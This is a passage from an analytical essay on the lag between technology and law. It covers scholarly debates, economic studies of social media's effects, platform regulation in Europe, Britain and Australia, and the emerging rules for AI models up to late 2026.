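The second problem is that institutions are slowing down. Legislatures can handle only a few subjects in each session and often wait for a disaster before acting. Regulators have to produce more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and the courts, a burden legal scholars call "ossification". Courts are slow too. In 2001 an appeals court judging Microsoft's treatment of its competitors had to consider conduct from six years earlier, and remarked that six years was like an eternity in the computer industry.

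One of Marchant's examples supports a different conclusion, because the outdated law was too strict and the delay in updating it did not leave the public unprotected. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that caused cancer in animals. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

Showing that the lag is growing would require comparing delays from different periods. The delays for steamboat boilers, medicines and cars do not rise steadily, but three cases are too few to rule out a growing lag.

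The evidence is better on American agencies, which normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before issuing a final one. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, by Jason and Susan Yackee, studied every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that they issued many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed up some rules, though this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. The Yackees' *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) extended the investigation back to 1950 and again found little support for a serious slowdown. *In Search of Slowness* (2012), in The Regulatory Review, mentions an older study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no connection between White House review and how long a rule took.

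In reply, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* argues that what counts as too long depends on values, and that many people who know the agencies well consider the delays serious. Those people may be right that rules take too long. But the pacing problem exists only if rules take longer than they used to, and expert dissatisfaction is weak evidence that they do.

A stronger objection is that researchers can time only the rules an agency proposes. If an agency avoids regulating a difficult new technology because it expects years of litigation, no slow rule appears in the data. Marchant cites research suggesting that the American road-safety regulator had largely given up making rules. The Yackees' findings are good evidence against a general slowdown, but agencies could issue plenty of routine rules while avoiding difficult new technologies.

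### Technology as an outside force

In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones (2017) objects to the theory that law lags behind technology. She calls it a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently of society and then forces society to change. If that were true, the same invention should lead to similar legal changes wherever it arrives. But Jones finds that the treatment of printing, cameras, computers, the internet and drones has varied greatly from place to place. She quotes Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, who argues that even Western countries have accommodated the same technologies in quite different ways.

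Jones also argues that people choose whether to call a technology new, and often have something to gain from the choice. At a workshop on autonomous systems in Washington in 2016, industry representatives pointed out that ordinary cars already had cruise control and automatic parking. If driverless cars were not new, there would be little need for new rules. Other participants emphasised the possible effects on jobs, traffic and privacy.

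The history of printing supports Jones, since the authorities in Spain, the German cities and England made very different choices about the same machine. Ogburn's example of accidents also supports her, because judges and legislators repeatedly chose who should bear the cost of injuries. In his foreword to Marchant and colleagues' book, Peter French begins with the Luddites and says that institutions have since been "unable or unwilling" to keep up with technology. Inability and unwillingness call for very different remedies. Parliament was certainly able to act quickly against the Luddites.

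The best reply to Jones is that laws can vary from place to place and still nearly all arrive late. A technology can also be an outside force for one government even though people created it. Charles V, for example, could not control most of the printers who published Luther, but he had to deal with the results of their choices. Jones is right that technology does not determine law, but governments may still have too little time to respond.

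### Gaps in particular laws

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks that describing law and technology as being in a race makes it harder to see what actually goes wrong. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she sorts the legal problems that follow new technology into four kinds. A technology may need special rules, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared.

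In vitro fertilisation, which creates embryos outside the body, left lawyers unsure whether an embryo was a person, property or something else. In most places, stealing an embryo was not a crime. Railways could not follow the existing rule that carriers deliver goods to the customer's premises, because trains ran on fixed tracks.

These difficulties are real, but *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) calls them "relatively rare and quite specific". Cars with electric windows, for example, don't need a new traffic code. When a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature, it followed earlier cases about telegrams. On this view, lawyers should look for the particular rule that no longer fits, and courts, agencies and law reform bodies should repair it.

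This is a useful correction to sweeping claims about obsolete law, but the number of legal puzzles does not measure harm. Before 1966 there was hardly any federal law on car design, so it raised no puzzles about how to apply it. One missing rule of this kind can matter more than many puzzles about signatures.

Bennett Moses also sets aside legal changes that result from a technology's wider social and economic effects. That makes sense for a theory of legal doctrine, but it leaves out the threshing machine and the automatic telephone exchange, which took away people's work without making any existing law hard to apply.

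### The case for general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators usually do more harm by acting than by waiting. People marvel at an invention, then fear it, and then demand a law. But judges can already apply general rules about carelessness, fraud and broken contracts, and Dickinson thinks these cover most new cases, including false statements by AI chatbots.

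Dickinson's main historical example is the lift. New York's Haughwout department store installed the first passenger lift in 1857, but removed it because customers refused to use it. As lifts became common, courts applied the ordinary rule that owners and builders must take reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed statutes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson suspects that this law pleased the operators' union.

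Dickinson argues that statutes written for particular technologies go out of date, protect established interests, and discourage better designs. British factory law gives this some support, because the spread of steam power soon weakened the Act of 1802. Dickinson also accepts that rulemaking has become slow and rigid. Marchant concludes from this that governments need faster procedures, while Dickinson concludes that they should make fewer rules for particular technologies. Both arguments are weaker if the Yackees are right to doubt that rulemaking has slowed so much.

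Lifts also show what general law can miss. In an 1880 New York case that Dickinson cites, a person who fell into a lift shaft lost the suit because there was no evidence of how the door came to be open. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed an injured person's claim against a manufacturer because the two had no contract. Some later statutes required automatic doors and safety clutches, which could prevent accidents without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

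Ogburn's test case is a stronger reply. Negligence law was exactly the kind of general law Dickinson recommends, and it covered industrial accidents throughout the nineteenth century. Yet workers received no compensation for 44% of the 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated. In Illinois, only 53% of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. Dickinson could answer that the courts should have dropped the employers' three defences. Ogburn considered that and still thought compensation laws would have been better, because lawsuits were slow and legal costs took 10% to 50% of the award.

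Dickinson concedes that it can be hard to show who was at fault when an opaque computer system causes an accident. He suggests that courts could hold the maker liable without proof of fault, or require it to prove that it took care. Either would be a large change for a judge to make alone, though judges have made similar changes before.

### Which delay each writer means

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different delays. Ogburn's half-century runs from when accidents became numerous to when states passed compensation laws, so it includes both recognition and legislative delay. Collingridge addresses recognition in his second premise, and in his third he explains why legislation and enforcement become harder afterwards. Marchant mainly discusses legislative delay, including the time agencies take to write rules. The Yackees test only part of that delay,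 and they do not measure how long officials take to notice a harm.

Jones asks how much of the legislative delay is a choice, which matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring the delay. Bennett Moses focuses on how long it takes to repair an existing rule that no longer fits the technology. Both views are compatible with Marchant's claim that many rules arrive late.

In Dickinson's view, there is often no legislative delay, because a binding general rule was in force before the technology existed. The question then becomes how that rule is enforced. American workers in 1900 had a right to sue a careless employer, so the law was on time by Dickinson's measure. It was decades late by Ogburn's, because most workers could not expect to recover what an injury had cost them.

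## Social media, 2004 to 2026

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. By 2021 about 4.3 billion people, more than half the world's population, used social media, typically for about two and a half hours a day. Most of the laws written specifically for the platforms date from 2017 or later. Whether those laws came late depends on what harm the platforms had done by then. That harm is harder to establish than the harm done by steamboats, because people who become depressed or lose faith in their government usually have several reasons. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which some people gained or lost access to social media for reasons unrelated to their state of mind.

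### Students and depression

Facebook spread from one American college to the next for two and a half years before it opened to everyone. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. In a made-up example, if depression rose by three points in the first group and one point in the second, the estimated effect of Facebook would be two points.

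Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that they were comparing their own lives unfavourably with those of their classmates. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank.

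Harvard and other selective colleges got Facebook early, so the estimate of its effect would be wrong if mental health at those colleges was already changing differently than at others. To account for this, Braghieri and colleagues allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend in mental health. They also compared students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time, and found greater harm among those who had used it longer.

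A bigger limitation is that Braghieri and colleagues studied a version of Facebook that no longer exists. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that early Facebook had no content feed and no general photo sharing, although the US Surgeon General cited the study in an advisory on young people and modern social media. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under what they call relatively strong assumptions.

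### Paying people to log off

In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics on the largest experiment so far in giving up social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The others were paid $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the experiment measured the effect of staying off for five more weeks.

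People in the group that left Facebook for longer reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041. Taken alone, the Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016, which means that if Instagram had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 1.6% of the time. But the researchers tested dozens of outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.14, which did not meet the standard they had set in advance.

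Both effects are small. The average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect. People moved most of their Facebook time, and all of their Instagram time, to other apps, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when people put their phones away.

Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay also misses whatever those friends arrange there. Students at a college that had never had Facebook did not face that problem, and neither would teenagers in a country that kept them all off it at once. The campus study's design therefore makes it the better guide to a national ban, though it is less useful for judging the apps that teenagers use now.

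The same experiment, reported in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), found that leaving either platform made little or no difference to people's political views, their dislike of the other party or their beliefs about election fraud. Those who left participated less in politics online. People who left Facebook also knew less about general news, but may have believed less misinformation. The result is evidence against large immediate effects, but slower effects remain possible because six weeks off a platform is probably too short to undo opinions that people formed over a decade.

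### Attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and campaigners recorded 3,335 incidents against them between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds were damage to refugee housing, and there were also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tracked these incidents across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party, to measure how active its supporters were in each municipality and how much they posted about refugees each week.

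In weeks with many anti-refugee posts on the AfD's Facebook page, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used the page. To test whether hostile places were simply reacting more strongly to the same news, Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook had a major outage across Germany, and at places that lost their internet connection. In both cases the link between posts and attacks disappeared. Posts on the AfD page about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks. The pattern also held when they measured Facebook use by the number of people following Nutella's page, which has no particular politics.

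The two kinds of outage are not equally good evidence. The summary statistics imply only about 300 cases of a municipality losing its internet in a given week. At the average rate of 0.007 attacks per municipality per week, about two attacks would have happened in them with the internet working, so a result based on their absence is fragile. Facebook's own outages affected the whole country in nine of the 111 weeks, when about 270 attacks would normally have happened. That is a much larger number, but those nine weeks could differ from the rest in other ways. Facebook outages also tend to last for hours, and it is surprising that a few hours offline could cancel the effect of a week's posts.

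Müller and Schwarz think Facebook spreads existing hostility toward refugees and pushes some people to act on it. They do not claim that it creates the hostility. Müller and Schwarz (2020) add that right-wing posts used narrower and more loaded content than news reports did. Facebook probably had some effect on violence, but the evidence is too limited to say how many of the 3,335 incidents would not have happened without it.

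### Mobile internet and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse freely and share video on a phone. They combined maps of coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. If only the people who gained access changed their minds, their confidence fell by

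2.5 / 0.39 ≈ 6.4 points.

Telephone companies may have built networks first in places that were changing in other ways. To account for this, Guriev and colleagues used lightning as an instrumental variable and found the same result. Frequent strikes cause power surges, which make networks more expensive to run and slow their expansion. Older mobile networks, which carried little beyond calls and texts, did not reduce confidence in government, and 3G did not affect confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

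The fall in confidence may not have been a harm. It occurred only in countries that did not censor the internet, and 3G made people more aware of real corruption, including cases exposed by the leaked Panama Papers. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose. For voters elsewhere, losing confidence in a corrupt government may have been a benefit.

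The results for Europe are harder to explain by voters becoming better informed. Across 102 elections in 33 countries, the average expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their government was corrupt, some should have moved to ordinary opposition parties. Guriev and colleagues did not have the data to test whether false stories explained this pattern. They also measured mobile internet as a whole, so they can't say how much of the effect came from social media.

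### The dispute over teenagers

Neither of the mental health studies covered children under 16, who are now lawmakers' main concern. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. He points out that the decline began as smartphones became common, appeared in several countries and was worst among girls. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replies that nearly all the evidence is correlational, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online.

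More studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle this. A 2022 review already covered 226 of them, and when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the answers were wrong in unpredictable directions. Their experiment offers only a rough guide to size. One index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. If Instagram had the same effect on teenagers as on adults, it would account for about a ninth of that:

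0.041 / 0.37 ≈ 0.11.

The true share could be larger, because the effect seemed stronger for women under 25 and teenagers who use Instagram may also affect those who do not. It could also be close to zero. Official bodies have been just as divided. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet say social media was safe enough for children. Seven months later a committee of the National Academies concluded that research did not show social media had changed the health of adolescents as a whole.

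A court can establish some harms without settling the dispute over how social media affects the average user. For example, it can find that an adult used a platform to groom a child, or that an advertiser defrauded a pensioner.

### The American liability shield

Congress adopted the most important American rule on social media eight years before Facebook existed. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts cannot treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that an online service could be liable for defamation because it removed some posts and left others. It wanted websites to be able to remove offensive material without taking on that risk.

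Section 230 came early, like the rule on atomic power, but it protected the companies from claims by the public. It also weakens Dickinson's argument that ordinary law already covers most new technologies. Judges could have applied general negligence rules to harmful posts, but they read Section 230 broadly and dismissed most such cases. Congress narrowed it for sex trafficking in 2018 and otherwise left it unchanged.

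Lawyers avoided the shield by suing over the design of the platforms instead of the content. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that their design had addicted her as a child. Thousands of similar claims were pending. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies had probably harmed one person, so its verdict does not settle the scientific dispute about teenagers. But it did hold the companies liable for their design, 30 years after Congress passed the shield.

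### Germany, the European Union and Britain

European governments and Australia wrote new laws for the platforms, with regulators to enforce them.

| Law | Adopted | Main duties began | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Network Enforcement Act | June 2017 | January 2018 | Facebook, €2 million, July 2019 |
| EU: Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 |
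| UK: Online Safety Act | October 2023 | March 2025 | 4chan, £20,000, October 2025 |
| Australia: minimum age of 16 | November 2024 | December 2025 | none by October 2026 |

Germany and Britain each issued their first penalty about 24 months after adopting their laws, and the EU did so after about 38 months. The full enforcement delay is longer, because a single fine does not amount to regular enforcement.

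Germany acted first, with a law that required large platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or face fines of up to €50 million. The Federal Office of Justice planned to employ about 50 people to enforce it. The first fine, only 4% of the maximum, was against Facebook for reporting too few of the complaints it received. The law may still have worked, because platforms could avoid fines by deleting more. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that it reduced crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This finding would overstate the law's effect if attacks in those towns would have fallen faster than elsewhere anyway after the refugee crisis peaked.

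The Digital Services Act replaced most of the German law. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and explain how they will reduce those risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission has well over 100 staff for this work, and the platforms pay a fee towards the cost. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a campaign group's review, covers the investigations, preliminary findings and fines of those six months. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping. It also reached a preliminary finding that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, and called Meta's assessment of the risk "incomplete and arbitrary".

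Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported that the Commission later made a preliminary finding that the design of both platforms encouraged addictive use. The European Commission (2026) announced another preliminary finding against TikTok in November. On 3 December, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported that Meta had made legally binding commitments to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge its decisions.

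On the same day, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over fraudulent advertisements. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that had appeared billions of times in the EU, some using AI to imitate public figures. Meta had identified the risk in its first annual assessment, and the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four assessments. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this finding, which Meta can still contest. Nobody has yet measured whether the Act has reduced fraud or any other harm.

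Britain took even longer to legislate. The government published its plans in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then had to write codes before the duties could apply. It expected to spend about £169 million on preparing for the Act by 2025. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and its first fine under the Act went to the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information. The clearest effect so far has been on visits to pornography sites. British visits to the largest one fell by nearly half within about two weeks of age checks becoming compulsory in July 2025. The real drop was smaller, because many people downloaded software that makes them appear to be in another country.

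### Australia's minimum age

Australia passed the first national law to keep children under 16 off the main platforms. Since December 2025, companies including Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not penalise children or their parents. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces it. The government had raised the regulator's base funding to A$42.5 million a year in 2023.

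By June 2026 the platforms had removed more than five million accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). That would be about two for each of Australia's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, yet many children were still using the platforms. Some of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use, and others were easy to replace.

Surveys give a better idea of the effect. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the regulator's own figures for the first three months:

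| Children under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

After Australia's social media ban for under-16s, the share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using a platform fell by only a twentieth. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the reductions were clearest on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Children do not seem to have turned to chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in their chatbot use, though nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest.

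Researchers at Australia's University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents from before the country's social media ban for under-16s until three months after it took effect. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. About two thirds of the adolescents had faced an age check, most often a request to state their age or submit a photo. Between 15% and 19% used fake accounts, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's.

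Daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use among the younger groups would otherwise have risen too, the law had more effect than a before-and-after comparison suggests. With just 408 participants of different ages, this is only a possibility. Neither survey measured whether the law had achieved its purpose of making children happier.

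The regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks, and in March it announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reports that the bill would also let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. By October the regulator had its new powers, and the maximum fine was A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026).

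*Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the regulator as still preparing its case at that point. It had shown it could go to court in July, when it sued Telegram over videos of terrorist killings (*eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material*, AdNews, 2026). The age limit is harder to enforce because companies need only take "reasonable steps", and the regulator has to prove that theirs were inadequate. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that private lawyers brought a class action against Meta in October without waiting for the regulator, days after the government had said it would act against the company.

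Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have all moved towards similar laws, before anyone knows whether Australia's has improved children's health.

### Evidence, free speech and enforcement

Governments were slow to act on teenagers' mental health mostly because the evidence was uncertain. The Surgeon General's advisory came 19 years after Facebook launched, and Australia passed its law only 18 months after the advisory. The campus study's data ended in the 2000s, but the study did not appear until 2022. The companies were partly responsible for the uncertainty, because they held the best data and published little of it. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The US Senate held a hearing within weeks.

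The lack of proof barely delayed Germany's law on online hate speech. The justice minister began pressing the platforms for voluntary action in 2015, and parliament passed the law less than two years later, before economists had measured any effect of such speech on violence. Meta's own reports also identified the problem of scam advertisements on Facebook early, and fraud was already illegal everywhere. The delay there came from weak enforcement, including the time a fair procedure takes.

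The United States could punish large platforms. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a privacy agreement. But the First Amendment limits what American governments can do about lawful speech, and judges have blocked several state laws on age checks and children's accounts. Americans chose this limit on the state, and removing it would do harm of its own. The First Amendment does not explain why Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law, which would raise fewer free speech problems.

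Lobbying probably accounts for some of that failure. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying that year. The money may not have been decisive, because civil liberties groups also opposed the bill, fearing officials would use it to suppress material they disliked. From 2021, politics and constitutional law were bigger obstacles in the United States than ignorance of the risks. In Europe and Australia, where the laws passed, the main problem has been getting the companies to obey them.

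### Shutdowns and repression

Some governments responded to social media within days by shutting off the internet. Mass protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011, partly organised on Facebook, and three days later the authorities ordered internet providers to disconnect almost the whole country. Service stayed off for five days, but the protests grew, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Iran cut off internet access for most of its population for about a week in November 2019, while security forces killed at least 304 protesters by Amnesty International's count. In Kashmir, India blocked the internet in August 2019 and did not restore fast mobile service for 18 months. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

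A government needs much less capacity to shut down the internet than to enforce an age limit on social media. A shutdown only requires orders to a few telephone companies that depend on government licences, whereas enforcing an age limit requires a regulator to find out how foreign companies treat millions of individual accounts. A shutdown also cuts off everyone who needs the internet for work, banking or calling an ambulance.

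Other rulers used the platforms themselves. Officers in Myanmar's army ran fake Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The company admitted the following year that it had not done enough to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. A regulator could have asked it to hire more staff who read Burmese, but the state that would have had to appoint the regulator was carrying out the attacks. When the army seized full power in February 2021, it blocked Facebook within three days.

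Governments can also use democracies' laws to justify repression. In July 2017, within weeks of the German law, members of Russia's ruling party introduced a bill modelled on it, but with a much broader definition of illegal content. Censorship can help such governments keep public confidence. Guriev and colleagues found that the spread of 3G did not reduce confidence in government where the state censored the internet, even though more people were getting online.

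## AI rules and the bodies that enforce them, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the European Commission had already proposed a law on AI, and China already regulated the algorithms that recommend videos and news. Neither had written rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which can draft text, write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Over the next four years, governments wrote those rules and hired people to enforce them, while the models kept improving.

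### How fast the models improve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is a version of an index that combines many tests into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

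The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

If the estimate is right, research itself must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, making two in all. Doubling the total to four while computing power still contributes one unit requires

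4 − 1 = 3 units from better methods,

or three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes

3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The agreement between these figures offers only limited support for them, since the model is very simple and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

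For a government, faster progress means that a fixed legal timetable covers more change. The European Union, for example, gave AI companies a year from August 2025 before it could penalise them for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. If progress doubled in October 2025, that year contained

2 + (10 × 2) = 22 months

of progress at the earlier pace, or 16 months at the lower estimate of 1.4. This does not mean that harms or legal problems arrived twice as fast, any more than Marchant's figures on computer chips did.

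METR's work also depended on Anthropic's permission. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). If testers cannot tell what a model can do, officials will take longer to recognise a danger from it.

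### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, and strict duties for high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the timetable, explains that Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The final text appeared in July 2024.

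The Commission proposed its AI bill 19 months before ChatGPT's release, but it had not foreseen the technology that would matter most. This fits Collingridge's premise that nobody can predict a technology's effects while it is new. It also shows that a wrong prediction can be corrected, since legislators changed the bill before it became law.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved some of the Act's dates. The Parliament adopted it in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of the month.

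| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Power to fine makers of those models | August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the power to enforce them came 12 months later. Both came much faster than American car safety law. The rules on high-risk uses will have taken six years and eight months from the proposal to take effect, even though the Commission had foreseen those uses.

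One reason for postponing them was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows official European standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had the same problem as American boiler inspectors after 1838, when the law required boilers to be safe but did not say what made a boiler safe.

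Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement allowed more time but did not fix the Act's real faults, which she considers to be overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. If she is right, a faster timetable would have made things worse. The lack of standards suggests that legislators underestimated how hard it would be to turn these demands into instructions an engineer can follow, but it does not settle whether the demands are excessive.

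The same amending law also tightened the Act in one respect. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth banned practice, covering AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. Apps that digitally undress women had existed since at least 2019. The problem became a political scandal around the start of 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok produced such images in large numbers. The ban took effect that December, about 11 months after the scandal and more than seven years after the first apps.

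### China and the United States

China regulated generative AI faster. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies whose public services could influence opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their models, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A technical standard required companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that the authorities considered unacceptable.

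China's rules serve political censorship as well as safety, since they require content to uphold "core socialist values". They also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. China's speed is evidence that a state with an established system of internet control can quickly extend it to a new product, but it is weaker evidence that a state can respond quickly to dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

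In the United States, President Biden issued an order in October 2023 requiring the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

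The states went ahead with their own laws, and California's took effect in January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to state officials. Illinois will soon make them hire independent auditors, and California will soon oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

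In June 2026 the federal Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking.

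### The enforcers

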